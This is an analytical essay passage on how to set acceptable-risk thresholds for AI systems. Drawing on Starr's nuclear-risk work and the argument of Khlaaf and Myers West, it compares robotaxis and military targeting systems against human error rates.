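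Starr also distinguished between valuing harm to individuals and valuing harm to society. Today, individual risk means the chance that a given person dies in a year, and societal risk means the chance of an accident that kills many people at once. Starr observed that autocratic governments and military organisations give most weight to the welfare of the whole, while democracies combine individual and collective welfare. Khlaaf and Myers West conclude that AI companies adopt an autocratic standard in the name of defending democracy when they decide for themselves how much risk to accept for national advantage.

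This idealises the past a little, since aviation's one-in-a-billion target originated with specialists on the Concorde programme and few passengers have heard of it. But regulators later adopted it in rules that anyone could read and challenge, and the manufacturer could not change it to meet a deadline. A threshold that a company writes for its own product lacks that protection.

Starr proposed an upper limit on acceptable risk from nuclear power of about one death a year per 10,000 people, similar to the risks that people accept in everyday life. His design target was one in 100 million, about a hundredth of the smallest risk that everyone faces from natural hazards. The passage from Starr that Khlaaf and Myers West quote also gives the target as 0.1 deaths a year per million people, but one in 100 million is 0.01 per million. The slip does not affect their argument, since a target of one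 in 100 million is 10,000 times stricter than the upper limit.

### Is the average person the wrong yardstick?

Khlaaf and Myers West reject average human performance as a measure of acceptable risk. They note that the older literature did not compare machines with human error, because no amount of human labour could replace a nuclear reactor. AI does replace human labour, but they argue that it fails differently and less predictably than people do, so regulators should judge it as they judge other dangerous technology.

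Their conclusion is too strong for cars. A robotaxi trip often replaces a trip with a human driver, and a regulator that ignored the risks of human driving could ban a service that prevents injuries. Starr himself made a similar comparison when he based his upper limit on risks that people already accept.

They are right, however, that the average is a poor target. Americans drive about 3.2 trillion miles a year, which at the death rate Kalra and Paddock used means about 35,000 deaths, or roughly one for every 10,000 people. The risk from average human driving is therefore almost exactly at Starr's upper limit, the most he thought anyone should tolerate. A car that only matched average human driving would carry 10,000 times the risk he wanted designers to aim for.

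The average also includes unsafe drivers, which makes it a weaker standard. Suppose impaired drivers cover 10% of the miles and crash ten times as often as sober ones. The average crash rate is then 1.9 times the sober rate, so a robotaxi that matched the average would crash nearly twice as often as a sober driver. A robotaxi with 82% fewer crashes than average would have about a third of the sober driver's rate. Waymo's injury record on city streets would meet the stricter standard of matching a sober driver, but a much weaker record could match the average without meeting that standard.

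An average can also hide a change in who gets hurt. If a system prevented 100 crashes caused by drunk drivers but caused 50 in which cars hit road workers, total crashes would fall, and road workers would be less safe. A regulator would need a separate limit on the risk to road workers.

Military targeting shows most clearly why matching the human error rate is not enough. Suppose a team of analysts reviews ten possible targets a day and wrongly approves 5% of them, or one every two days. A system that reviews 1,000 targets a day with the same error rate makes 50 mistakes a day. It could cause a hundred times as many wrongful attacks, and no commander could recheck that many decisions by hand. For the system to make no more mistakes than the analysts, it would have to be wrong only once in 2,000 decisions, or the commander would have to limit how many targets it reviews.
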